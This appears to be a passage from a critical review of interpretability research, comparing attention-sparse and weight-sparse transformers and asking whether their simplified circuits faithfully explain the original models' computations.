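These graphs depend on cross-layer transcoders, networks that approximate the feed-forward layers with features that can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that these transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same behaviour. Five heads working in parallel could be an example. Draye and colleagues used transcoders on both versions of GPT-2, so the comparison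 between them is more reliable than any one graph.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse patterns

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the model's weights sparse instead of its attention. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

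For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits from an ordinary model with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. The first feed-forward layer computes whether a token opens a string and which kind of quotation mark it contains. A later attention head uses the first result as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Researchers can read the rule for where this head attends from the weights, without guessing it from many attention patterns.

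Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One of its heads has queries close to zero and the same key at every token, so it attends evenly to the whole text. Its values mark opening brackets, and the average of these values indicates how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares this average with a threshold. Although the first head attends as broadly as possible, its rule is simple and the model needs it for the task. A penalty on attention entries would push a model away from this solution, which resembles that of the bracket models with uniform attention discussed earlier.

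The bracket circuit also led to a correct prediction. Since the head averages over the whole text, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list too early. The model did make this error, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

One of the project's researchers comments in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the big advantage of sparse weights is that they leave no interference weights. The paper reports more cautiously that some concepts are still spread over several parts that also do other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

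But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Draye and colleagues converted GPT-2 in one week and OLMo in two weeks, using a single GPU.

### Whether the clean model explains the original

A sparse model can make nearly the same predictions as the original and still compute them differently. Draye and colleagues accept this and say they want to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. They compared the most important heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 on two tasks and found an overlap of 40% to 50%. They don't say how many heads they compared, so the overlap is hard to judge against chance. Two random sets of 60 of the model's 144 heads would overlap by about 42%, and two random sets of 10 by about 7%.

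The attention entries overlapped much less. When a sparse head kept k entries, only 5% to 10% of them were among the k largest entries in the original head, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. So the sparse patterns are not simply the original patterns with the small entries removed. The original head may still have used the other 90% or more of the kept entries, since large entries can be sinks and small ones can matter.

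Researchers could directly test whether the attention entries that the sparse model keeps matter in the original model. They would run the original with its own values and attention weights, but replace the contributions of all other entries with averages that don't depend on the text. They could then compare the loss with the loss from keeping the same number of the original's largest entries, or of random ones. If the sparse model's entries gave the lowest loss, they would probably mark information that the original uses. A failure would be harder to interpret, because heads can exchange roles during further training, so the test should also pool the entries of all heads in a layer. Draye and colleagues report no test of this kind.

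Gao and colleagues built "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one at every layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a run could start in one model and finish in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into its signal for a single one, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

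The edit shows that both models hold corresponding information at that layer, but not that their heads attend to the same tokens to get it. To test whether they do, researchers could close one gate in a bridged model with sparse attention, use the result to predict how cutting the corresponding attention entry would change the ordinary model's answer, and then make that cut.

A circuit may misdescribe the sparse model it comes from. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that their circuits don't match the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues note that replacing activations with averages is a weak test. In early experiments, their circuits performed much worse when the replacements were activations from other texts.

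### An older doubt

The idea that sparse attention is easier to interpret goes back further. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested it on text classifiers, using two datasets labelled by sentiment and one labelled by topic. Each classifier encoded the text with a recurrent network or a transformer, then applied attention to the encoder's output. The paper compared softmax with sparsemax, which picks the valid row of weights closest to the scores and often sets some of them to exactly zero. For the scores of 1, 3, 0 and 1 in the row for "loudly", sparsemax gives "dog" all the weight.

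Meister and colleagues found that many words influenced a model's decision even when its attention was sparse, which suggests that sparse attention doesn't identify the reasons for the decision. They measured each word's influence by changing its vector slightly or by leaving it out. One reason the influence was so widely spread is that the encoder had already mixed information from different words into each vector. On a scale from 0 (a vector depends on one word) to 1 (it depends equally on all of them), the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. Making attention sparser also weakened the correlation between a word's attention weight and its influence. They concluded that, without concrete evidence, nobody should assume sparse attention makes a model easier to interpret.

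One of their results seems to show the opposite. They write that influence became more spread out as attention became sparser, but they report correlations between the two of −0.41 to −0.94, and by their own definitions negative values mean that influence became more concentrated. They also cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did make explanations more useful.

The objection about mixed words doesn't apply to a transformer's first layer, where each vector contains only a token and its position, so a large attention entry points to a word. In later layers, how well the objection holds depends on how much the earlier layers have mixed the tokens. Draye and colleagues' penalty applies to every layer, so it should reduce this mixing, but they don't measure how much mixing occurs.

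### Few entries, but which ones

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey Draye co-wrote, lists interpretable attention patterns as the benefit of attention-sparse training. I think the evidence supports only the claim that there are fewer entries to explain. Random scores can produce sparse rows, and a penalty on the number of entries doesn't require the remaining ones to follow a short rule.

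Unlike ordinary training, the penalty pushes the model to drop attention entries that don't affect the loss. The entries that remain are therefore better candidates for an explanation than the large entries in a pattern learned without the penalty.

But several entries can be equally good. In the head that tells French from Finnish, every token of a text has the same value, so one open gate per row is enough, and the task doesn't favour any token. After training with the penalty, closing that gate would remove the head's output at that position, yet there might still be no rule for which token the head attends to. In the task with 16 random bits, even the ideal sparse pattern has three entries per row that no rule shorter than the table can predict.

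Researchers could test whether the penalty makes rules easier to find by trying the same class of rules on the original model and the sparse one. Draye and colleagues show sparse heads with recognisable patterns, such as diagonals and induction, but they don't report how many of the remaining entries such rules predict, in the first layers or anywhere else.
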